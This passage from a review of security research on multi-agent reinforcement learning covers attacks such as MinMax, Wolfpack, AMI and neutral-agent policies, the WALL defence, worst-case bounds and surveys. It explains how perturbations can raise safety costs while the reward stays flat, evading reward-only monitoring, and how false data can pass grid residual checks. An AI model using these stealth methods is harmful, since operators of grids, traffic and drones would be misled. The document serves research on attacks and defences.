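| MACPO | 66.1 | 128.8 | 106.5 | 126.4 | 129.8 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 21.4 |
| WCMASAC | 7.2 | 8.1 | 13.2 | 18.8 | 26.3 |
| HASAC-Lag | 26.9 | 46.9 | 35.3 | 43.1 | 46.8 |

When the attacker altered three agents' observations, a MAPPO-Lag team that had never broken the limit broke it about 21 times per run. Its reward rose slightly, from 618.7 to 626.6, so an operator who monitored only the reward would have had no reason to investigate.

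With MACPO and HASAC-Lag, random noise on three agents raised the cost about as much as MinMax-C did. Random noise also lowered the reward by 5 to 8 per cent, which MinMax-C did not, so MinMax-C's main advantage against these two algorithms was that it was harder to notice.

Modelling the other agents' response seems to account for only part of the damage MinMax-C does. An earlier attack also uses the cost critic but ignores how the other agents compensate. When it altered three agents' observations, the increase in cost was 71 to 89 per cent of MinMax-C's. Results varied widely between runs.

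Another version, MinMax-R, uses the reward critic instead of the cost critic. It can still cause unsafe behaviour because actions with a high reward may be close to a safety limit. For example, a car that crosses a junction faster may get a higher reward but leave less room for others. In the running-robot task, MinMax-R raised the safety cost more than any other attack.

An operator could detect these attacks more easily by recording the safety cost itself. Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the observed cost with the critic's prediction and looking for periods when the cost rises but the reward doesn't. They did not test this defence, and it would depend on reliable measurements, since an attacker who could falsify the data used to calculate the cost might also hide the violations.

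### How the worst case grows

Zhu and colleagues also derived an upper limit on the harm. If the attacker alters the observations of $m$ agents for one step, the expected safety cost rises by at most

$$2m^2 \epsilon L\, c \left(p + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

$L$ limits how quickly an agent's action probabilities can change with its observation, $c$ limits how much one agent's action can affect safety, and $p$ is the highest probability, over all joint actions, that the next state is unsafe.

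The number of agents appears twice in the derivation. A change of size $\epsilon$ shifts one agent's action probabilities by at most $L\epsilon$, so $m$ agents together shift the joint probabilities by at most $mL\epsilon$. Changing the actions of $m$ agents can also affect the cost up to $m$ times as much as changing one. The product of these two bounds is proportional to $m^2\epsilon$.

The bound for an attack that lasts the whole run has an extra term that grows with $m^3\epsilon^2$, because each altered action can also lead the team into states it would not otherwise reach. The table uses the invented values $L = 1$, $c = 0.1$, $p = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$.

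| Attacked agents $m$ | Size of change $\epsilon$ | Largest rise, one-step attack | Bound on the rise, continuous attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 10.2 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 33.5 |

For the one-step attack, doubling $\epsilon$ doubles the bound, and doubling $m$ quadruples it. The bound grows faster for the continuous attack.

These are upper bounds on the damage, not measurements of it, and they can be far too high. If each step costs at most 1, the total discounted cost with $\gamma = 0.9$ cannot exceed 10, but two of the bounds in the last column are above 10.

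The measured costs grew much more slowly with the number of agents. In the robot-hand task, attacking two agents instead of one multiplied the increase in cost by between 1.3 and 1.9, rather than by four. A larger $\epsilon$ did not always cause more harm. With two or three attacked agents, the attack on the WCMASAC team was most effective at an $\epsilon$ of around 0.06. The experiments do support the weaker conclusion that, within the tested range, attacking more agents usually did more harm than making larger changes to their observations.

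### Outsiders who act only through ordinary behaviour

An attacker can also follow an adversarial policy without controlling a team member or altering any data. Li and colleagues trace this approach to work on two-player games, and the solar plants in Veith and colleagues' simulation used a similar one.

*Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies an attacker who controls a neutral agent, which is on neither the victims' team nor their opponents' and affects the victims only through the environment they share. Victims may have trained against hostile play because opponents have an obvious reason to interfere, but a neutral agent seems to take no part in the contest. The experiments used StarCraft and simulated driving.

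Suppose two delivery robots have learned to take turns in a narrow corridor. A third robot from another company repeatedly stops near the entrance, without breaking any rule or sending a false message. Each delivery robot waits for it to move and also waits for the other, so both arrive late.

Many of the defences described earlier would not help against a neutral agent. Authentication, comparison of sensors and repair of altered data are designed to detect or correct false information, but the victims' observations of the agent are accurate. An operator could restrict access to the environment, which may be possible in a warehouse but not on a public road, or train the team with a wider range of unfamiliar agents.

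How much the victims respond to outsiders also limits the attacker's influence. A voltage controller that uses only its own readings would respond to a neighbour's solar plant only if the plant changed the voltage, whereas a drone that avoids nearby traffic has to respond to every aircraft it detects.

### Training a team to withstand these attacks

Of the three team attacks, only Wolfpack has a tested defence. Lee and colleagues' defence, WALL, trains a team while Wolfpack replaces some of the team's actions. They started with QMIX teams trained for one million time steps and trained them for another three million. The next table shows average percentage win rates across the six StarCraft battles. ROMANCE is an earlier defence that trains a team against the evolved attackers.

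| Attack used in training | No attack | Random actions | Evolved attackers | Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random actions | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| Evolved attackers (ROMANCE) | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| Wolfpack (WALL) | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

WALL handled the two attacks it had not seen in training better than the teams trained specifically for them, without reducing the win rate when nobody attacked. In Lee and colleagues' example, agents that were not under attack moved to protect those that were, so the team no longer depended on a few particular helpers.

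Training against weaker attacks transferred less well. ROMANCE lost far more often under Wolfpack than under its own training attack, and did no better under Wolfpack than a team trained with random actions. Training with random actions still raised the win rate under Wolfpack from 39.4 to 63.5 per cent, whereas in Pan and colleagues' power-grid experiment, training with random disconnections gave no protection against a learned attacker. Random actions may have helped these teams by forcing them to cope with a wider range of situations, but neither study tested that explanation.

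The evidence for transfer covers only StarCraft battles and the attacks in the table, all of which replace actions. The attackers used for testing were trained separately from those used in training, but the Wolfpack attackers in both cases used the same method. Nobody has shown whether WALL would withstand false observations, a hostile teammate or a neutral agent.

The training attack can also be too severe. In the battle with eight units on each side, targeting three helpers during training gave the best protection. With fewer, the team did not learn to handle coordinated attacks, and with four, learning deteriorated.

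### What white-box tests on games can show

These experiments may be weak evidence about attacks on real systems. Li and colleagues themselves call attacks on observations highly impractical when the attacker needs the victim's parameters and complete control over what the victim observes. To attack a self-driving car this way, for example, someone would have to obtain the car's neural network and alter the camera images at every time step. Wolfpack requires even more control, since an attacker who can replace a robot's actions already controls its movements.

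In StarCraft battles, a few poorly coordinated actions can lose the game. A power grid or a set of traffic signals may have slower dynamics, independent safety limits and human operators. A fall in the StarCraft win rate from 98.7 to 39.4 per cent therefore can't be used to predict how many voltage violations or crashes a similar attack would cause.

Zhu and colleagues reply that white-box attacks serve as security audits. A developer can use full access to its own system to look for failures that a weaker test might miss. Li and colleagues similarly argue for using AMI to test a team before deployment. For this purpose, it doesn't matter whether an outsider could carry out the same attack today, because the test is meant to find how the system fails rather than estimate how often it will be attacked.

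The reply is convincing for audits of a particular system. If a developer finds that small errors in three agents' observations make the system exceed a safety limit, the weakness exists whether or not an attacker knows about it, and sensor faults might also trigger it. But an experiment on StarCraft teams tests a training algorithm only in StarCraft. To audit its controller, a power company would have to repeat the test on its own policy, with a realistic simulator and the limits and checks that operate in the field.

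Pan and colleagues' grid attacker and the attacker at the Cologne junction both did serious harm without access to the victim's policy. It is therefore a weaker objection to say that attackers lack white-box knowledge than to say that they may have no way to alter observations or actions.

Even an attacker with access may not be able to compute the changes in time. MinMax took about 0.6 seconds to compute them for each time step in the robot-hand simulation. That would be fast enough for highway signs that change every 30 seconds, but too slow for a controller that acts several times a second, unless the attacker used faster hardware or trained a network to produce the changes directly.

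AMI avoids several of these objections because it needs no access to the victims' data during an attack, and the robot experiment shows it can work outside a simulator. But the attacker still needs control of one team member and a realistic simulation of the team to practice on. How practical the threat is depends on how easily someone could obtain both.

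## Why multi-agent learning has received less security study

Researchers were publishing attacks on single reinforcement learners by 2017. *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes itself as the first robustness analysis of cooperative teams, so security work on cooperating learners started about three years later. The paper tested an attack in StarCraft II that combined a learned adversarial policy with gradient-based changes to observations. Whether security work on cooperating learners is still behind is harder to establish, because that depends on which papers are counted.

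### What the surveys found

The most useful count comes from a January 2023 survey by Standen and colleagues. They searched Scopus, a research database, and the proceedings of ten conferences on artificial intelligence, data mining and computer security for papers published since 2010. Search terms for attacks on reinforcement learning returned 160 papers, and terms for attacks on multi-agent learning returned 88. They also found 147 papers that cited well-known work in the field. They kept 57 of the 350 papers they collected, requiring each to include an experiment and either an attack on trained agents or a defence against one.

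They concluded that there were numerous attacks and defences for single agents but few for MARL. The survey's citations and tables allow a rough comparison:

- Thirty of the papers it cites use the Markov decision process, and seven more use a version in which an attacker alters the observations. Both models have one agent. Only four papers use the Dec-POMDP or a variant of it.
- Its tables of defences have 28 entries. Four of these protect cooperating reinforcement learners, and they come from three papers.

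These numbers are approximate. A paper can use a single-agent model to describe a system with several participants. One of the 30 does this, with an attacker that targets a group of sensors reporting to a central agent. The survey also excluded poisoning and backdoors. Apart from papers found through citations, it left out journals and the conferences where engineers publish work on power grids, transport and radio networks.

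A small number of security papers does not by itself show that a field has been neglected, because the field may be small. Suppose there were 20,000 papers on single-agent learning, 200 of them about attacks, and 2,000 on multi-agent learning, 20 of them about attacks. Single-agent learning would have ten times as many attack papers, but they would make up 1 per cent of the papers in both fields. Standen and colleagues counted only security papers, so their survey can show that few security studies of multi-agent learning existed, but not that the field received less security research for its size than single-agent learning did.

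Other surveys are less suited to counting. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) classifies more than 80 papers on the security of reinforcement learning. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) defines its subject with a single-agent model, and none of its nine main sections is devoted to MARL. *Security and Privacy Issues in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reviews attacks on both single-agent and multi-agent systems. Wu and colleagues chose "representative" papers from 2021 to 2025, so counting those papers would not measure the field.

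Surveys of applications differ in how prominently they treat security. In transport, Donatus and colleagues' abstract (2025) lists five core challenges: scalability, non-stationarity, working out which agent deserves credit for a reward, limits on communication, and the gap between simulation and reality. It does not list attacks, although it includes robust communication among future directions. In wireless networks, Zhang and colleagues (2025) do not mention security when comparing their survey with six earlier ones, though they note that one of the six discusses robustness and resilience. In edge computing, *Beyond the Edge* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which covers both single-agent and multi-agent learning, lists robustness, security and privacy among the open issues.

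General surveys of MARL also vary in their coverage of security. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (2023) has a subsection on robust cooperation, which covers altered observations, noisy messages and training against evolved attackers.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since studied several questions that Standen and colleagues left open in their 2023 survey. The survey suggested that an attacker who altered observations and actions together might succeed with smaller changes to each. *SAJA* (2025) presents such an attack on MARL, and the table lists other examples. Some of this work appeared in 2023, soon after the survey.

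| Question open in early 2023 | Later work |
|---|---|
| Which agent should an attacker target at each moment? | Lee and colleagues' Wolfpack; *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*; Standen and colleagues (2026) |
| Do messages made of a few fixed codes resist attack? | Standen and colleagues (2026) |
| Can one agent's failure spread through a team? | Li and colleagues' AMI; Fang and colleagues' BLAST |
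| Does a defence work against attacks it was not designed for? | Lee and colleagues' WALL |
| Can an attacker alter observations and actions together? | *SAJA* |

Standen and colleagues also ask whether agents that share one policy are more vulnerable than agents with different policies. They expected so, partly because the policies of such agents vary less. None of the experiments described in earlier sections compared the two groups under the same attack.

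Research on attacks and defences has continued. *Camouflage Adversarial Attacks on Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) introduces a new attack on what agents perceive. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concern the robustness of teams. Some attackers also need less access than before. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the attacker controls only a neutral agent.

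These examples show that MARL security is an active field, but not that the gap is closing, because single-agent research continues as well. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026), for instance, analyses when reward poisoning can succeed in a class of single-agent problems. To measure a change in the gap, someone would have to repeat the 2023 search with the same criteria and count all the papers on each kind of learning.

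### Late growth and costly training

Deep MARL developed later than single-agent deep reinforcement learning, which can explain why security research on it started later, but not why it continued to receive less study. *Scaling up multi-agent reinforcement learning for large agent teams and long-horizon tasks* (2026) describes significant advances over the last decade. DQN, an early and influential single-agent algorithm, dates from 2013, and attacks on it followed in 2017. QMIX, one of the most widely used algorithms for teams, dates from 2018, and the first robustness analysis of teams followed two years later. If counted from the earliest deep MARL methods, around 2016, the delay was about four years, the same as for single agents.

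The computation needed for training may have slowed work on defences in particular. Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of training in six StarCraft battles, which required at least 24 trained teams even without repeated runs. Most of those teams trained for four million time steps. *Scaling up multi-agent reinforcement learning* still treats the number of agents and the length of the task as critical considerations for applying MARL to complex problems.

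Attacking agents that are already trained can take much less training or data than the agents themselves needed. The jammer that disrupted two learning radios trained for 20,000 time slots, 4 per cent of the 500,000 used to train the radios. Andam and colleagues sometimes needed observations from only 1,000 time steps. The demands of training therefore explain a shortage of tested defences better than they explain a shortage of attacks.

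### More attacks to choose from

An attacker of a team has to choose victims as well as times and entry points. Suppose an attack may alter 5 of the 100 time steps in a run. Against one agent there are

$$\binom{100}{5} = 75{,}287{,}520$$

ways to choose the steps. If there are ten agents and the attacker picks one victim at each of the five steps, this number grows by a factor of $10^5$. If the attacker can also choose each time between the victim's sensors and its messages, it grows by another factor of $2^5 = 32$, to about 240 trillion. And this counts only where and when to attack, not what false value to insert.

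The mathematical models have to grow too. Standen and colleagues found that none of the existing models could represent every kind of attack in their survey, so they extended the partially observable stochastic game. In their version, agent $i$ receives

$$o_i' = \begin{cases} v_i\big(o_i,\ \Delta_i,\ \Sigma_i(s)\big) & \text{if } \Theta_i(s) \le \alpha,\\ o_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The function $\Sigma_i$ selects which entries of the observation the attacker changes, $\Delta_i$ limits the size of the change, and $v_i$ computes the altered observation. The attack takes place only in states where the value of the function $\Theta_i$ is at most the threshold $\alpha$. For example, an attacker might alter only the position entries of one drone, by at most 60 metres, and only when the drone is near a crossing. The corresponding single-agent model has just one function, which replaces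 the true state with a false one.

This variety helps explain why findings are hard to compare, since two studies may differ in victims, timing, entry point and budget all at once. It also makes defences harder to evaluate, because success against one combination may not carry over to another. It less obviously explains why there are few papers, since more possible attacks also give researchers more to study, and they don't have to try every combination. Standen and colleagues' later attack, for example, uses gradients to narrow the choice.

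### Telling an attack from a teammate that is still learning

In the earlier example, two warehouse robots can lift a crate together. If an attacker diverts robot B in 15 per cent of the training trials, robot A's average reward for lifting falls from 10 to 7. It falls by the same amount without an attack if B, which is still learning, tries carrying boxes in 15 per cent of the trials. A cannot distinguish the two cases from its rewards alone. B should experiment less as it learns, so a persistent loss would suggest an attack or a fault, but by then A would already have learned from the bad trials.

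Landolt, Würsch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cybersecurity* that when agents' actions are combined, it is hard to trace a reward back to what one agent did. In a simulator, an experimenter can get around this by running the same training with and without the attack, but each version needs several runs because results vary randomly.

The difficulty applies mainly to attacks during training and to defences that look for unusual behaviour. Standen and colleagues counted only attacks on teams that had finished training, whose policies are usually fixed during the test, so the difficulty cannot explain the gap they found.

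### What researchers test and measure

Most of the team attacks described above used StarCraft or similar games. A free, widely used benchmark makes attacks easier to study, and much of the early work on single agents also used video games, so the reliance on games does not explain why there were few team attacks. It does limit what the results cover, because games leave out the safeguards around real equipment.

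Application papers model real equipment in more detail but often measure only how well it performs when nobody attacks it. Examples include the offloading studies by Gebrekidan and colleagues and by Tang and Wong, and the work on antenna tilt by Mendo and colleagues.

Averages can also hide harm to a few devices. Suppose 100 devices normally complete their tasks in 0.2 seconds, and an attacker slows five of them to 2 seconds. Those five now take ten times as long, but the average rises only to 0.29 seconds, which might look like the effect of a busy period.

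Some application studies have addressed security. Taher and Sarwat tested attacks on a MARL voltage controller for microgrids, and Zongo and colleagues trained their drones to withstand false positions. Engineers can therefore change their habit of focusing on performance. That habit is one of the better-supported explanations for the lack of evidence about applications.

### Separate research communities

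Relevant work is spread across machine learning, computer security, control engineering, transport and communications, which use different words for similar problems. A machine-learning researcher might describe a false voltage reading as an observation perturbation, while a power engineer would call it false data injection. Standen and colleagues searched for papers using the word "adversarial" or "attack", so they could have missed a paper on "Byzantine resilience" or "robust coordination".

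Researchers can miss existing surveys even in their own field. In 2025, Wu and colleagues wrote that they knew of no comprehensive review covering both attacks on deep reinforcement learning and training methods to resist them, although Schott and colleagues had published a survey on that subject in 2024. Donatus and colleagues also describe research on MARL in transport as fragmented.

A search for "multi-agent" and "attack" can also return papers in which the learners are usually the defenders, not the victims. For example, Landolt and colleagues survey MARL as a tool for defending computer networks, as do Finistrella, Mariani and Zambonelli in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cybersecurity*. Landolt and colleagues do, however, name robustness against attacks on the learners themselves as an unsolved problem.

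Some of the apparent gap may therefore come from how people search. How much is unclear, because finding out would require searching each of these fields using its own vocabulary.

### Few systems in the field

Multi-agent learning has few deployments, such as the signs on Interstate 24, so few operators have a reason to pay for a security test and researchers have few real interfaces to examine. But this cannot be the main reason it has received less security study than single-agent learning, because researchers attacked single agents that played Atari games without waiting for anyone to deploy them.

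Deployment has more effect on the kind of evidence available to researchers. Without access to a working system, they have to guess what an attacker could reach, how quickly an operator would respond and which checks would stop a false value.

### Does older security research already cover the risk?

The gap may matter less than it appears to, because engineers have studied Byzantine faults, jamming and false data for decades. Many protections for MARL systems do not depend on how the controller learned. Authenticated links, signed software updates and independent sensors would help just as much if a fixed rule controlled the speed limits or the inverters. The attackers in Poland also exploited familiar weaknesses with known remedies.

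The older methods protect against particular failures, though, and learned teams can fail in other ways. A classical result on Byzantine faults is that $n$ computers can agree on a value despite $f$ faulty ones if

$$n > 3f.$$

Ten drones could therefore agree on what each drone has reported even if three of them sent conflicting messages. But this would not protect them from GPS spoofing, because the drones could still agree on a false report.

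Random channel hopping, studied in research on jamming, offers a similar partial protection. If a sender and receiver hop among 16 channels in a secret random order, a jammer that covers one channel hits them in only 1/16 of the time slots, however long it has studied them, because it cannot predict their next channel. A learned policy tends to favour the channels that work best, and the learning jammers described earlier exploited this regularity. Random hopping would remove it, but the radios could no longer favour good channels.

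For false data, power engineers have long compared measurements with a model of the grid. Let $x$ be the true state and $z = Hx + e$ the measurements, where $H$ describes how the measurements depend on the state and $e$ is noise. The operator computes an estimate $\hat x$ by least squares and checks whether the residual $z - H\hat x$ is small. Suppose an attacker adds $Hc$ to the measurements, for some shift $c$. The estimate becomes $\hat x + c$, and the new residual is

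$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat x + c) = z - H\hat x.$$

The residual has not changed, so the check detects nothing. For example, suppose three meters measure the same voltage of 1.04 p.u. An attacker who subtracts 0.06 from only one reading makes it visibly differ from the other two, but if the attacker subtracts 0.06 from every reading, all three still match, at 0.98.

An operator can use this theory to work out which false readings would pass the check and which meters most need protection, but not how a learned controller would respond to those readings. One shift in the readings might cause a small correction, while another of the same size might make several inverters push the voltage in the same direction. Finding the dangerous shifts requires testing the trained policies together.

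Checks for false data also cannot detect a hostile teammate or neutral agent that acts only through ordinary behaviour. Research on Byzantine faults can still help. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* cites work that treats Byzantine-robust cooperation as a game in which agents have incomplete information about one another.

### What incident records can establish

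Neither the jammed drone show in Hong Kong nor the attack on Polish energy sites is evidence of an attack on MARL. Catalogues of attacks on AI are another possible source of such evidence. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes one of them, MITRE ATLAS, as a catalogue of the tactics and techniques used against AI-enabled systems.

In such sources, "multi-agent" can mean something other than MARL. The agents in their own paper are AI systems that use software tools and share memory. The paper compares 16 security frameworks, including MITRE ATLAS, against 193 threats, such as misleading approval screens and harmful instructions that spread from one agent to another. Its scores are therefore of little use for assessing the security of inverters or radios trained with MARL.

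An attack on MARL could also occur without being catalogued as one. Maintenance staff might log a false 30 mph limit on a highway as a faulty radar sensor, and a jammed radio as ordinary interference. The operator might not know that the controller used a learned policy, or might keep the incident confidential.

Even a perfect record would say little while so few systems operate. If attacks on a system occur at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per year, the probability of none in $T$ years is

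$$e^{-\lambda T}.$$

With $\lambda = 1.5$ and $T = 2$, this is about 5 per cent. If one system went two years without an attack, that would therefore be weak evidence against any rate below 1.5 a year. If operators recognized only one attack in ten, the probability of two years with no recognized attack would also be about 5 per cent at a rate of 15 attacks a year.
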